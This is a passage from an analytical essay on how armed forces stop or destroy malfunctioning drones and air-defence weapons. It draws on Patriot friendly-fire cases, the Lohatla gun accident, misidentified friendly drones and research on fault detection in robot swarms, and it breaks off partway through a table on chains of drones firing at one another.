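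The shootdown may still have helped Russia. Without it, the drone might have come down further inside Ukraine in better condition, much like the American RQ-170 stealth drone that Iran captured in 2011. The missile and the fire may also have destroyed the software and sensors that Russia most wanted to protect. Only Ukraine and its partners know, and they have good reason to keep quiet about anything valuable they found.

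### Destroying a Reaper after it had landed

American forces destroyed a disabled drone in a very different way on 31 August 2025. A Reaper was returning to its base after 19 hours in the air when its engine stopped. Its crew could still steer it from a base in South Dakota. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, signed in August 2026, describes two automatic and two manual attempts to restart the engine, all of which failed. A liaison officer then told the crew to land as softly as possible to preserve the aircraft, and they chose a flat, isolated patch of desert. They lost the link when the drone was below 2,000 feet. It came down close to the chosen spot, still armed, and its landing gear collapsed.

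American forces removed the sensitive equipment from the wrecked Reaper and demolished the rest where it lay because of "the circumstances and the location of its landing". The loss was $23.6 million, with no reported injuries or damage to civilian property. The Air Force did not name the country or say how the wreck was demolished. *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* (White, 2026) describes the crash as previously unreported, so the public knew nothing about it for almost a year, whereas the Okhotnik was on social media the same day.

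Destroying an aircraft on the ground protects secrets better than shooting it down. A missile explodes wherever its fuse sets it off, and the pieces of the aircraft fall over a wide area, some badly damaged and some hardly at all. A team beside a wreck can remove the radios, computers and sensors, blow up the rest, and check the result. But the team has to reach the wreck before the enemy does and hold the site long enough to finish. In 2025 any such team would also have had to work beside live weapons.

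If nobody can stay at the site, forces usually attack from the air instead. White notes that American forces commonly bomb disabled aircraft to keep them from an enemy, as they did with two MC-130 special-operations planes inside Iran in April 2026. This can work on enemy ground if the pilots know exactly where the aircraft is and strike before anyone moves it. Russia would have struggled to meet either condition at Kostiantynivka.

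So if capture is the main worry and the crew can still steer, it may be better to land the weapon somewhere accessible and destroy it there. This is rarely possible with a runaway drone, so the commander has to shoot it while the wreckage will still fall on ground his own side can reach, or accept that a hit may only reduce what the enemy recovers.

### The payload and the evidence

Shooting a drone down does not make its weapons safe. The glide bomb that came down among houses at Kostiantynivka was of a 250-kilogram class. The photographs show only part of it, so it is unclear from them whether the rest exploded, burned or broke up. At Palmdale the drone was unarmed, and all the dangerous munitions came from the interceptors. When the drone is armed, people on the ground may be in danger from both its weapons and the interceptors' munitions, and bomb-disposal teams may not know what the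 drone was carrying.

Destruction can also remove the evidence of what went wrong. Air Combat Command appointed the investigators of the 2025 Reaper loss three months after the crash, and they had no part of the aircraft to examine. They relied on data logs, maintenance records and laboratory tests. The manufacturer, General Atomics, reproduced the pattern in the fuel data by suddenly closing a valve on a test system. The investigators concluded that a wire had probably rubbed against its housing inside the fuel control unit, which meters fuel to the engine, and that stray voltage from it had closed the valve. This met their required standard of "more likely than not", but they could not confirm it by inspecting the wire.

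Other investigators without wreckage have learned less about the cause of a crash, though nobody had destroyed these aircraft on purpose. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a Reaper that crashed in Africa in November 2023 also attributes the crash to the fuel control unit. Tests narrowed the fault to either a loss of air pressure in one line or the failure of a small motor, but the investigators could not determine which. Another Reaper came down after its propeller separated from the engine. According to *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025), General Atomics thought a retaining ring had most likely failed, but the lead investigator could not establish a definitive cause because the wreckage was "unrecoverable".

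An unexplained fault matters most if the rest of the fleet may share it. After a mechanical failure, engineers can inspect the suspect part on every other aircraft. If an autonomous weapon has attacked the wrong target, they need to know what its sensors recorded and how its software classified the target. Inspecting an identical weapon may not reveal the fault, which may appear only with that combination of inputs. The Reaper's data survived the demolition of the aircraft, but a weapon on a radio-silent mission sends no data home, so shooting it down may destroy the only record of why it went wrong.

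## Air-defence weapons that fired on their own side: Patriot in 2003 and a South African gun in 2007

In the cases so far, a drone went astray and its own side had minutes or hours to shoot it down. An air-defence weapon can do damage in seconds, and it usually has a crew beside it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft, and an American fighter pilot fired on another battery that had locked its radar on him. In South Africa in 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers of its own regiment. These cases show how much harm an armed machine can do before anyone stops it, although none of these weapons was roaming in search of targets.

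### How Patriot classifies a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. According to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, the battery's computer classifies an approaching object by its speed and altitude and, for aircraft, by its identification friend or foe (IFF) signal. MIT Technology Review describes how operators see this classification as an icon on a screen. The battery needs an operator's approval to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

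Patriot's automatic mode was not designed for skies full of friendly aircraft. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces its firing logic to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where a defender would accept a very high risk of error. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for an operator to approve each step. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper that the Army was relying on the automatic mode too much, but his warning had no effect.

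In 2003 the Patriot batteries were in Iraq and neighbouring countries to stop ballistic missiles and had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles such as the HARM, which home in on radar. This exception allowed a crew to shoot at an aircraft if the computer had misclassified it as such a missile.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The battery had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*.

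Three safeguards failed together. The computer misclassified the aircraft, the IFF system did not correct the mistake, and the operator, whose approval the battery needed to fire, gave it. Scharre argues that any one or two of these failures would have been manageable. US Central Command, which ran the war, blamed a fault in the Tornado's IFF transponder. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command cleared the Patriot crew of negligence because they had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules. The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed their self-defence rules, but Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that there were several contributory factors.

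The operator's approval was a weak safeguard because he was judging the computer's conclusion largely from the computer's own screen. An internal Army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question". Training had made this worse. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

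### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

On the afternoon of 24 March, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired a HARM and hit the radar, leaving the battery unable to aim. Nobody was hurt. An unnamed defence official explained in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003) that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery. Central Command said the missile had damaged the radar, according to Fox News, while Scharre and Trench Art write that the missile destroyed it.

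The pilot knew that a radar had locked on to him, but he almost certainly did not know whose it was. The Air Force insisted that he had been unaware it was a Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, also wrote that the aircraft had fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". The Board's account is better evidence than the press reports because its members had heard a briefing on the Air Force's investigation. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, thought the pilot might have taken the radar for an Iraqi one. He said in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot "did the right thing".

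Some of the pilot's colleagues did not regret the strike. Another F-16 pilot, quoted in Trench Art, said that Patriots had been regularly locking on to them and that there was now one less radar to do so. His remark shows how much pilots feared the Patriots, but it is not evidence that the pilot who fired knew what he was shooting at.

It is also unclear whether the battery was malfunctioning. A radar may lock on to a friendly aircraft without the crew intending to fire, and pilots had survived many such locks. The Los Angeles Times writes that the battery was preparing to launch, but does not say how this was known. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had left the battery on automatic while taking cover from Iraqi mortars, and that the software recognised the F-16 as friendly and did not fire. If so, the automation performed better than the pilot, but StrategyPage gives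 no source.

The attack was therefore mistaken self-defence rather than a decision to destroy a malfunctioning weapon. The pilot thought he was fighting the enemy, and nobody had weighed the harm of destroying the battery against the harm of leaving it alone. The Tornado's loss the day before was also mistaken self-defence, because a Patriot crew had taken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. After the pilot fired a real one at a Patriot battery, any crew that heard about it had more reason to believe the next warning of such a missile.

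Deliberately destroying the battery would have been a poor choice anyway. Soldiers were around it, and unlike a runaway drone, it could stop safely where it stood if they were told to hold their fire. Other pilots whose aircraft a Patriot had locked onto dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called the airborne radar controllers to get the battery to break its lock. Calling does not endanger the crew on the ground, but it takes longer than firing a HARM, and a pilot who expects a missile within seconds may not dare to wait for an answer.

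### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This was meant to give people a second look before a launch. It failed on 2 April, when a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

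There are two accounts of how this happened. In Hawley's, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, its seeker picked up the F/A-18.

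According to Central Command's account, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and the command centre then ordered two launches. The account includes no phantom missile or misunderstood order.

Hawley describes a launch that nobody intended, whereas Central Command describes a deliberate launch at the wrong target. The Defense Science Board also wrote that the battery had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile, which supports Central Command's account, but it warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. Hawley, who studied the shootdowns for the Army, is somewhat more convincing because he better explains how anyone could confuse a jet with a ballistic missile, which the official summary does not explain, but the matter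 is not settled.

According to the official account, the operators became "increasingly confident" that the missile was real when the second battery reported it too. But two Patriots with similar radars and software may well make the same mistake, and their agreement then makes the error harder to notice.

The Air Force then took away the Patriot batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers gave specific permission. The Patriots did not fire again in that war. This ended the danger to friendly aircraft without destroying any batteries, but controllers often could not have given permission in time to stop a ballistic missile, and Hawley points out that it was lucky no more came.

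### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and the board counted eight certain hits and one probable one. It identified three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- The IFF system then in use, Mode IV, "performed very poorly". Exercises had shown this many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
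- Air-defence systems shared too little information. A battery could be "very much alone", with a weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters.
- Patriot's procedures were largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

The last point explains how a weapon can seem reliable and still be dangerous. Patriots shot down two aircraft in 41,000 coalition sorties, or about one per 20,000. But the batteries engaged only 11 targets, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have been about one in 450 engagements. Operators would then have had much better reason to trust the software, even though it was no better.

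The board recommended repairing the IFF system, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over the battery's main actions. The Army said in a December 2004 statement, *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, that it had already added satellite radios at battalion level and improved the software that identifies and classifies aircraft. Hawley acknowledges that crews now learn to question the computer's classification, but he thinks their training is still too short.

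### Nine deaths at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, soldiers of the 10 Air Defence Artillery Regiment were holding a live-fire exercise at the South African Army's training centre at Lohatla. Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, facing ground targets to the north. The gun at the eastern end had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing. When it fired again, it swung left and sent a burst along the line. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured, according to the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007).

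Accounts of how long the burst lasted vary widely. Lekota told parliament that one barrel fired 15 to 20 shots in an eighth of a second. That is at least 120 shots a second, which is hard to believe for a single barrel of this size. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) gives a more plausible figure of eight shells in two seconds. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), published the day after the accident, reported that the gun fired hundreds of shells until both its magazines were empty, while an officer tried in vain to stop it. That report also gave different numbers of guns and injured soldiers, so it is probably the least reliable of the three.

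Two seconds is too short for any outside force to act. Someone would have had to notice the gun turning, realise it was going to fire on the crews, give an order, aim another weapon and hit the gun. An aircraft overhead would have been no faster. The nearest weapons were the other seven guns, whose crews had clamped the barrels to point north. Even if one of them had already been aimed at the faulty gun, firing it would have endangered the four soldiers operating that gun. Only a precaution in place before the gun fired could have helped, such as a physical barrier to stop it turning too far or an empty space beside it.

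The cause remains in dispute. Early theories included a software fault, and MountainRunner's blog post *Robot kills 9, injuries 14* passed on suspicions that the army had rushed upgrades to the guns. But Lekota said the crews had set all the guns to manual, aiming and clamping the barrels by hand, so the computer was not steering them. A military board of inquiry blamed a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. The police also found a mechanical failure and no negligence. Richard Young, a defence IT expert, disagreed about negligence, telling Engelbrecht that the end-stops, which keep a gun from turning outside its permitted arc, had apparently been missing.

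Both explanations could be right, since a broken part would explain why the gun turned and missing end-stops would explain why it turned so far. The mechanical finding is better supported because nobody has produced evidence of a software fault. So this was not a robot choosing to fire on soldiers, despite what the word "robot" in the blog's title might suggest.

The Lohatla accident still shows how a fault can affect a whole fleet. The inquiry's technical committee found that a pin had failed on a similar weapon in another country, and Lekota complained that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. A warning might have led the regiment to inspect its guns before the exercise.

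### How much harm a weapon does before someone stops it

Scharre's main concern about autonomous weapons is their damage potential, the harm that a faulty one can do before people stop it. It can be written as a simple formula, which is not his own:

harm = harm per second × seconds to stop × units sharing the fault

One gun at Lohatla killed or injured 24 people, in about two seconds by one estimate, or 12 people a second. Assuming an even rate, a device that stopped the gun after half a second would have limited the casualties to about six.

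The number of units matters most when the fault is in software. Scharre cites estimates that even rigorously tested software has 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code. At that rate, a program of 20 million lines, roughly the size of the F-35 fighter's software, would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most may never cause trouble, but every aircraft carries the same ones. The formula should count only units that have the fault and meet the conditions that trigger it. Scharre thinks the cause of the F/A-18's loss was too rare to recur, whereas the misclassification and IFF failure behind the Tornado's loss could have kept happening if nobody had been able to halt the batteries.

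The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty autonomous drones share a fault that makes them mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones. Each carries four missiles and destroys one vehicle every ten minutes. If no one intervenes, they run out of missiles after 40 minutes.

| What happens | Friendly vehicles destroyed |
|---|---|
| Only one drone has the fault, and its operators stop it after 5 minutes | 0.5 |
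| All twenty have it, and one order stops them all after 5 minutes | 10 |
| All twenty have it, and one order stops them all after 10 minutes | 20 |
| All twenty have it, and fighters shoot down one every 3 minutes, starting at minute 5 | About 58 |
| All twenty have it, and nobody intervenes | 80 |

A shutdown order that reaches the whole fleet after ten minutes saves 60 vehicles. Fighters that start shooting after half that time save only about 22, because most of the drones keep attacking until they are shot down. Destruction works well against a single faulty weapon, but against a shared fault it is slow unless there are nearly as many shooters as drones. Similarly, the HARM that hit the Patriot radar on 24 March did not affect the other batteries, and the F/A-18 was lost nine days later. The comparison assumes that the drones respond to the shutdown order. If the fault also blocks that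 order, shooting them down one by one may be the only option left.

### The reply that automation prevents human errors

The formula leaves out how often failures occur. People also shoot at their own side, and a machine that does so less often could save lives even if its rare failures are worse. Scharre concedes that autonomous weapons might fail less often than human-controlled ones. He also describes an automated safeguard that works better than a person. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, automatically marks a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft.

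Whether this reply succeeds depends on how often each system fails and how many aircraft each failure destroys. Suppose, again with invented figures, that human crews make one mistake in 1,000 engagements and lose one friendly aircraft each time. Software makes one mistake in 10,000, but destroys 20 friendly aircraft before anyone stops it. Over 10,000 engagements, the crews lose ten aircraft and the software loses 20, although it makes a tenth as many mistakes. If someone can stop the software after five aircraft, it is safer than the crews. So a weapon that fails less often is safer only if the losses per failure rise by a smaller factor than the failure rate falls.

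Commanders can limit the harm a failure does more easily than they can measure how often failures happen. They can restrict a weapon's ammunition, the area it operates in and the number in use. But they cannot learn from a few hundred tests whether it fails once in 10,000 engagements, especially if the failure requires an unusual combination of radars, aircraft and interference, as may have happened with the F/A-18.

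Scharre proposes combining the two, as C-RAM does, by having a person confirm each target after the software has ruled out friendly aircraft. He argues that although people failed to prevent the Patriot shootdowns, they stopped them from multiplying. They did, but slowly. The F/A-18 was shot down ten days after the Tornado, even though launchers had been put on standby in between as a precaution. The shootdowns stopped only when the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire.

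Hawley is more pessimistic about operators. He thinks people are very bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening at the right moment, and that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Tornado shootdown supports his view, since an operator had to approve the shot and did. An operator's approval is therefore most useful when the operator has information the weapon lacks, such as a controller's report of where friendly aircraft are, and enough time to use it.

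## Friendly drones mistaken for enemies, and machines that judge other machines

In January 2026, near Lyman in eastern Ukraine, the crew of a Ukrainian interceptor drone shot down an American-made Switchblade 600, an attack drone that another Ukrainian unit had launched at a Russian target. Ukrainian jamming had cut the Switchblade off from its operators. Unaware of this, the interceptor's crew mistook it for a V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and choose targets by itself. Their brigade, the 63rd Mechanised, published a video of the hit as a success against a Russian AI drone.

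### How a Ukrainian crew came to shoot down a Switchblade

Almost everything known about the mistake comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian specialist in radio communications who writes under the name "Flash". He recognised the Switchblade in the brigade's video, spoke to the pilots and then found out about the launch. Focus.ua's *Пилоты сбивают дипстрайки* quotes him at length. In his account:

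1. A Ukrainian group launched the Switchblade at an important target, after giving proper notice of the flight.
2. A widely used monitoring system marked the drone as hostile.
3. Ukrainian jammers went to work on it, and its operators lost control.
4. The drone flew back to a fallback point, where it was supposed to regain contact.
5. It circled there, but the jamming kept the link down.
6. Interceptor pilots saw a drone that the system marked as hostile and that behaved like an enemy, so they shot it down.

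Новини Донбасу, a Ukrainian news site, reports that a jammer happened to catch a friendly drone, which started circling and was then mislabelled as an enemy. Focus.ua reports that the mislabelling came first and led to the jamming, which caused the circling that seemed to confirm the label. Focus.ua is the better source here because it quotes Beskrestnov directly, while the other site summarises him. But no second witness has confirmed either version.

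The Switchblade's lost-link procedure apparently worked as designed, but it made the drone look more suspicious. The pilots told Beskrestnov that it had flown towards Ukrainian positions and studied them, and a drone returning from the front and circling over its own side would look much like that. A fallback routine therefore protects a drone only if the forces near the fallback point know about it. The easiest remedy was probably to switch off the jammer and let the operators reconnect, but the people doing the jamming didn't know they were blocking a friendly link.

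Forsal.pl, a Polish news site, blames the interceptor's operator for firing without checking. Beskrestnov says the pilots were not at fault. He is more convincing because he had talked to them and it isn't clear what they could have checked. The two drones look so alike that he thinks he would have needed time to tell them apart if he had not studied the Switchblade. Forsal.pl itself notes that most drones at the front carry no advanced IFF system.

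Beskrestnov also says that Ukrainian pilots sometimes shoot down their own long-range strike drones, worth $300,000 each, and that people keep sending him wreckage he recognises as Ukrainian-made. He gives no totals, so the rate can't be calculated. According to UNIAN's *Дружественный огонь ценой $300 тысяч*, he also wrote that some pilots are afraid to shoot at unfamiliar drones in case they belong to Ukrainian intelligence, and so let Russian ones fly home.

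He expects the problem to grow with the number of interceptors. Faster targets will also make it worse. Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Six seconds is too short to ask another unit whether it has a drone in the area, which may be possible in a minute.

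### A border patrol drone in Texas and a Reaper over the Red Sea

On 26 February 2026, the US military used a laser to shoot down a drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, on the Mexican border. Funk and Toropin (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, a US government agency. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it had malfunctioned. The agency had not told the Pentagon about the flight, according to four officials who spoke to the New York Times (DroneXL, 2026), so time pressure was not the main problem.

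The drone was small, according to The War Zone's *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*, and its loss was minor compared with the disruption that followed. The Federal Aviation Administration closed the area's airspace below 18,000 feet, and its wider restrictions were to last four months. Two weeks earlier, the same type of laser had shot down metallic balloons near El Paso. That time the authorities shut the city's airport for about eight hours, and airlines cancelled 14 flights.

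In a joint statement quoted in The New Republic's *Airspace Shut Down After U.S. Government Shoots Its Own Drone*, the Pentagon, the border agency and the aviation authority called the drone "seemingly threatening", did not say whose it was, and promised better communication. Democratic lawmakers blamed the White House for sidestepping a bill on training and coordination for anti-drone crews. The lawmakers had a political motive, but their diagnosis was close to what the agencies conceded. Reuters (2026) reported that Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to jointly investigate the laser's use.

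Notice of the flight would probably have saved the drone in Texas. The Switchblade was lost even though its launch group had given notice, because the label that the interceptor pilots saw was never corrected.

On 27 February 2024, the German frigate Hessen launched two missiles at an American Reaper drone in the Red Sea after asking nearby allies about the aircraft. Both missed. *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* (Sprenger, 2024) reports that the Reaper was flying without a transponder signal that would have identified it as friendly. The frigate had only just arrived in the region, where a European Union naval force and an American-led one were protecting the same shipping route. Hostile drones were a real threat there, and Germany's defence minister confirmed that day that the ship had also destroyed two of them.

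If allies are asked about an unidentified drone and do not recognise it, the drone is more likely to be hostile, but how much more likely depends on how many friendly drones they can identify. Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. If the allies can identify 80% of friendly drones and do not recognise this one, the chance that it is friendly falls from 50% to about 17%. If they can identify only 30%, it falls to just 41%. An officer who hears "not ours" may feel equally sure in both cases, even though the risk of firing at a friendly aircraft is much higher in the second.

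### What investigators concluded about Tower 22

On 28 January 2024, an enemy drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two unnamed officials who said the crew might have mistaken the drone for an American one returning to the base. Later findings do not support this explanation, though people still cite the attack as an example of such a mistake.

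*Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* (Horton, Nakashima and Oakford) reports that the military's initial assessment instead concluded that American forces had probably missed the drone because it flew so low. The Army's full investigation revised this. According to a Washington Post account based on the released parts of the report, carried by Stars and Stripes (2025), an unknown object appeared on radar at about 5:31 in the morning, while the watch team and the base's main camera were following the American drone as it landed. The explosion came four minutes later. The investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft".

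So the crew apparently never judged whether the attacker was friendly. Crew members said they had not seen it, and recalled two objects that they had taken for birds or thought too far away to matter. They also told investigators that watching the friendly drone may have distracted them. The Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report, and the withheld parts could qualify this account, but the released findings are much better evidence than what two officials said a day after the attack.

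Crews are quick to shoot because an unnecessary shot usually destroys only a drone, whereas ignoring an attacker can get people killed, as happened at Tower 22. The base had no weapon that could shoot down a drone, only electronic systems for disabling or diverting one, but an order to take cover could have saved people. That order would have done almost no harm if the object had turned out to be friendly, so the crew needed far less certainty to give it than they would have needed to fire.

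### How robots can detect a faulty companion

People made the decisions in all four incidents, and they often lacked information that somebody else had. Drones flying together might do better by monitoring one another. Engineers have studied this in robot swarms, which are groups of robots that have no central controller and act only on what they sense nearby and the messages they receive from their neighbours.

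In 2009, Anders Christensen, Rehan O'Grady and Marco Dorigo used fireflies that flash in unison as the model for a way to detect failed robots in a group. IRIDIA's *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots* summarises the method. Every robot flashes its lights at regular intervals and adjusts its timing to match its neighbours. A robot that has completely broken down stops flashing, and the others detect this. The researchers report that, in tests with real robots and in simulation, working robots detected failed ones correctly and promptly. In simulations where robots could also repair one another, the group survived fairly high failure rates.

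The method detects dead robots. A weapon attacking the wrong vehicles would keep flashing on time, so the others would count it as healthy. A healthy drone would look dead if an enemy jammed its signal. A single unit can also make methods of this kind fail. Guerraoui and Maurer (2015) point out that if units synchronise by averaging their neighbours' timing, one that signals too often can keep the whole group from synchronising.

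Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis (2017), in *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms*, looked at behaviour instead. They simulated 20 small robots, each of which could sense others up to a metre away. Detection has three stages:

- **Observation.** Each robot watches its neighbours for ten seconds and reduces what it sees to six yes-or-no features. One is whether the neighbour had company within 15 centimetres for most of that time. Another is whether it covered more than 15% of the distance it could have covered. The robots compare their observations and take the majority answer on each.
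- **Classification.** An algorithm modelled on the immune system learns, while the robots are working, which combinations of features are normal.
- **Voting.** The robots exchange verdicts on each neighbour, and a joint decision takes more than five votes.

The researchers report timely detection and few false alarms, though a designer can catch faults sooner only by accepting more false alarms. Ten seconds is a short time for robots that move at five centimetres a second, but too long for a crew with six seconds to react.

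The robots also rely partly on what the suspect transmits about itself. Each robot sends its neighbours a figure for how sharply it is turning, and they combine this with the distance they have seen it move, so a robot stuck in place with its wheels spinning does not pass as turning. This works for ordinary faults, but an intruder who had taken over a drone could send whatever figures made it look normal.

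Engineers call a unit that may send false reports "byzantine", and voting can guard against a limited number of them. If at most three units in a group send false reports, the group can require four accusations before it acts, because at least one of the four must then come from a working unit. The drawback is that four working units must have seen a real fault. Strobel and colleagues went beyond voting with a token economy recorded on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single robot controls. Robots spend tokens to report, and a robot whose reports keep conflicting with the others' runs out of tokens and loses its influence. *BayesCPF* (2025), a paper on swarms whose sensors are wearing out, cites this work.

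### Newer methods, and faults that most of the group share

*Bugs with Features* (2025) addresses a fault that older methods handled badly, in which a robot stops moving but still sends normal signals. Its healthy neighbours may then stay close to it. The paper proposes that robots measure one another's speed by camera and mark a neighbour as faulty if it is too slow. This method needs no radio, so it should also work under jamming.

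Faults that come and go are harder to catch because the robot may look healthy when it is checked. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes an algorithm that compares a robot's data with data that arrive over several backup paths. For each path, the algorithm calculates how much better a fault would explain the data than normal operation would. It reports a fault only if this figure exceeds a threshold on enough paths.

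Gradual wear is even harder to detect, because all the robots are wearing out at once and there may be no healthy majority to compare them with. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Detecting and diagnosing faults in autonomous robot swarms*, simulated up to 20 robots whose motors and sensors slowly deteriorated. With his detection method, the swarm averaged 70% to 97% of its performance in perfect conditions. The method often detected the wear early enough for a robot to reach a maintenance area under its own power. This suggests that fault detection could be used more gently in weapons, to send a doubtful one home before it fails.

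O'Keeffe also says that the main weakness of learning what is normal from the neighbours is that it works poorly when most of the group has the same fault. Identical software makes this likely in a fleet of weapons. If 19 of 20 drones had an error that made them attack friendly vehicles, the one that held its fire would look abnormal, and the others might well vote against it.

Alan Millard and colleagues avoided relying on a healthy majority by having robots simulate what a companion should be doing and compare it with what the companion does. *Adaptive Online Fault Diagnosis in Autonomous Robot Swarms* describes the approach. The designers must know the correct behaviour in advance, and Tarapore and colleagues object that this rules the method out for robots that adapt to changing conditions. A weapon in combat would have to adapt in this way. If the simulation contains the same error as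 the weapon, the comparison will not reveal it.

These experiments used small robots that moved about, often looking for objects to collect. Weapons add a difficulty that the experiments did not test. A drone diving at a friendly truck may move exactly like one diving at an enemy truck, in which case measuring its speed, turning or spacing would not reveal the mistake. The observer would have to identify the truck correctly, and an observer with the same cameras and software as the drone will probably make the same mistake.

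### Why most alarms could be false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when faults are rare. If 10 of 1,000 drones are faulty, a detector that catches 95% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy ones will flag about 10 faulty drones and 50 healthy ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty drones | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Healthy drones | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
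| All drones | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 59 drones, and about 50 of them are healthy. Only 16% of its alarms are correct, even though it could be described as "95% accurate". Healthy drones outnumber faulty ones 99 to 1, so even a small error rate on healthy drones produces more false alarms than correct ones.

That alone does not make shooting wrong. Destroying every flagged drone would mean losing 59 drones to stop 9.5 faulty ones, or about six for each fault stopped. Most commanders would accept that loss if a faulty drone would otherwise kill a dozen soldiers, but not if it would only drift into the sea. A commander who can order the flagged drones to disarm and land should do that first, because the 50 healthy ones would then survive.

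Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of healthy drones at every check, and its errors are independent, it will flag more than half of them at least once within 14 checks. At one check every ten seconds, that takes less than two and a half minutes. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the manufacturer says whether it applies to one check or a whole mission.

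A second detector would help a lot if it made different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it would clear all but 2.5 of the 49.5 wrongly flagged healthy drones and confirm 9 of the faulty ones, so 78% of the remaining alarms would be correct. If it repeated the first detector's mistakes, all 49.5 would stay flagged. This happened to Patriot crews in 2003, when a second battery reported the same false missile and made them more confident.

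Checking only drones that are already under suspicion also helps. Suppose 20 drones have left their routes and stopped responding, and 10 of them are faulty. The same detector would flag, on average, 9.5 faulty drones and 0.5 healthy ones, so 95% of its alarms would be correct. If a jammer then threw another 180 healthy drones off course, the detector would flag 9.5 faulty drones and 9.5 healthy ones, and only half of its alarms would be correct. Jamming therefore makes alarms less reliable even if the detector works as well as before. In the Switchblade case, the drone's own side was doing the jamming.

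### When one shot leads to another

So far, each false alarm has led to the loss of at most one drone. Many more could be lost if drones had the authority to destroy friendly drones they classified as faulty, because firing on a friendly drone is itself something a faulty drone might do. Other drones could then classify the shooter as faulty and fire on it, which could make them look faulty too. No drone had this authority in the incidents above, so what follows is only a model with invented numbers.

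Let k be the number of drones that observe each shot, and p the chance that any one of them wrongly classifies the shooter as faulty and fires on it. On average, each shot then leads to R further shots:

R = k × p

The first shot leads to R more, those lead to R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the chain dies out, after an expected total of 1 / (1 − R) shots. If R is above 1, the rounds grow on average until the drones run out of ammunition or of companions in range, or until somebody stops them. With 20 observers for every shot:

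| Chance that an observer fires (p) | Further shots per shot (R) | Expected total of shots |
|---|---|---|
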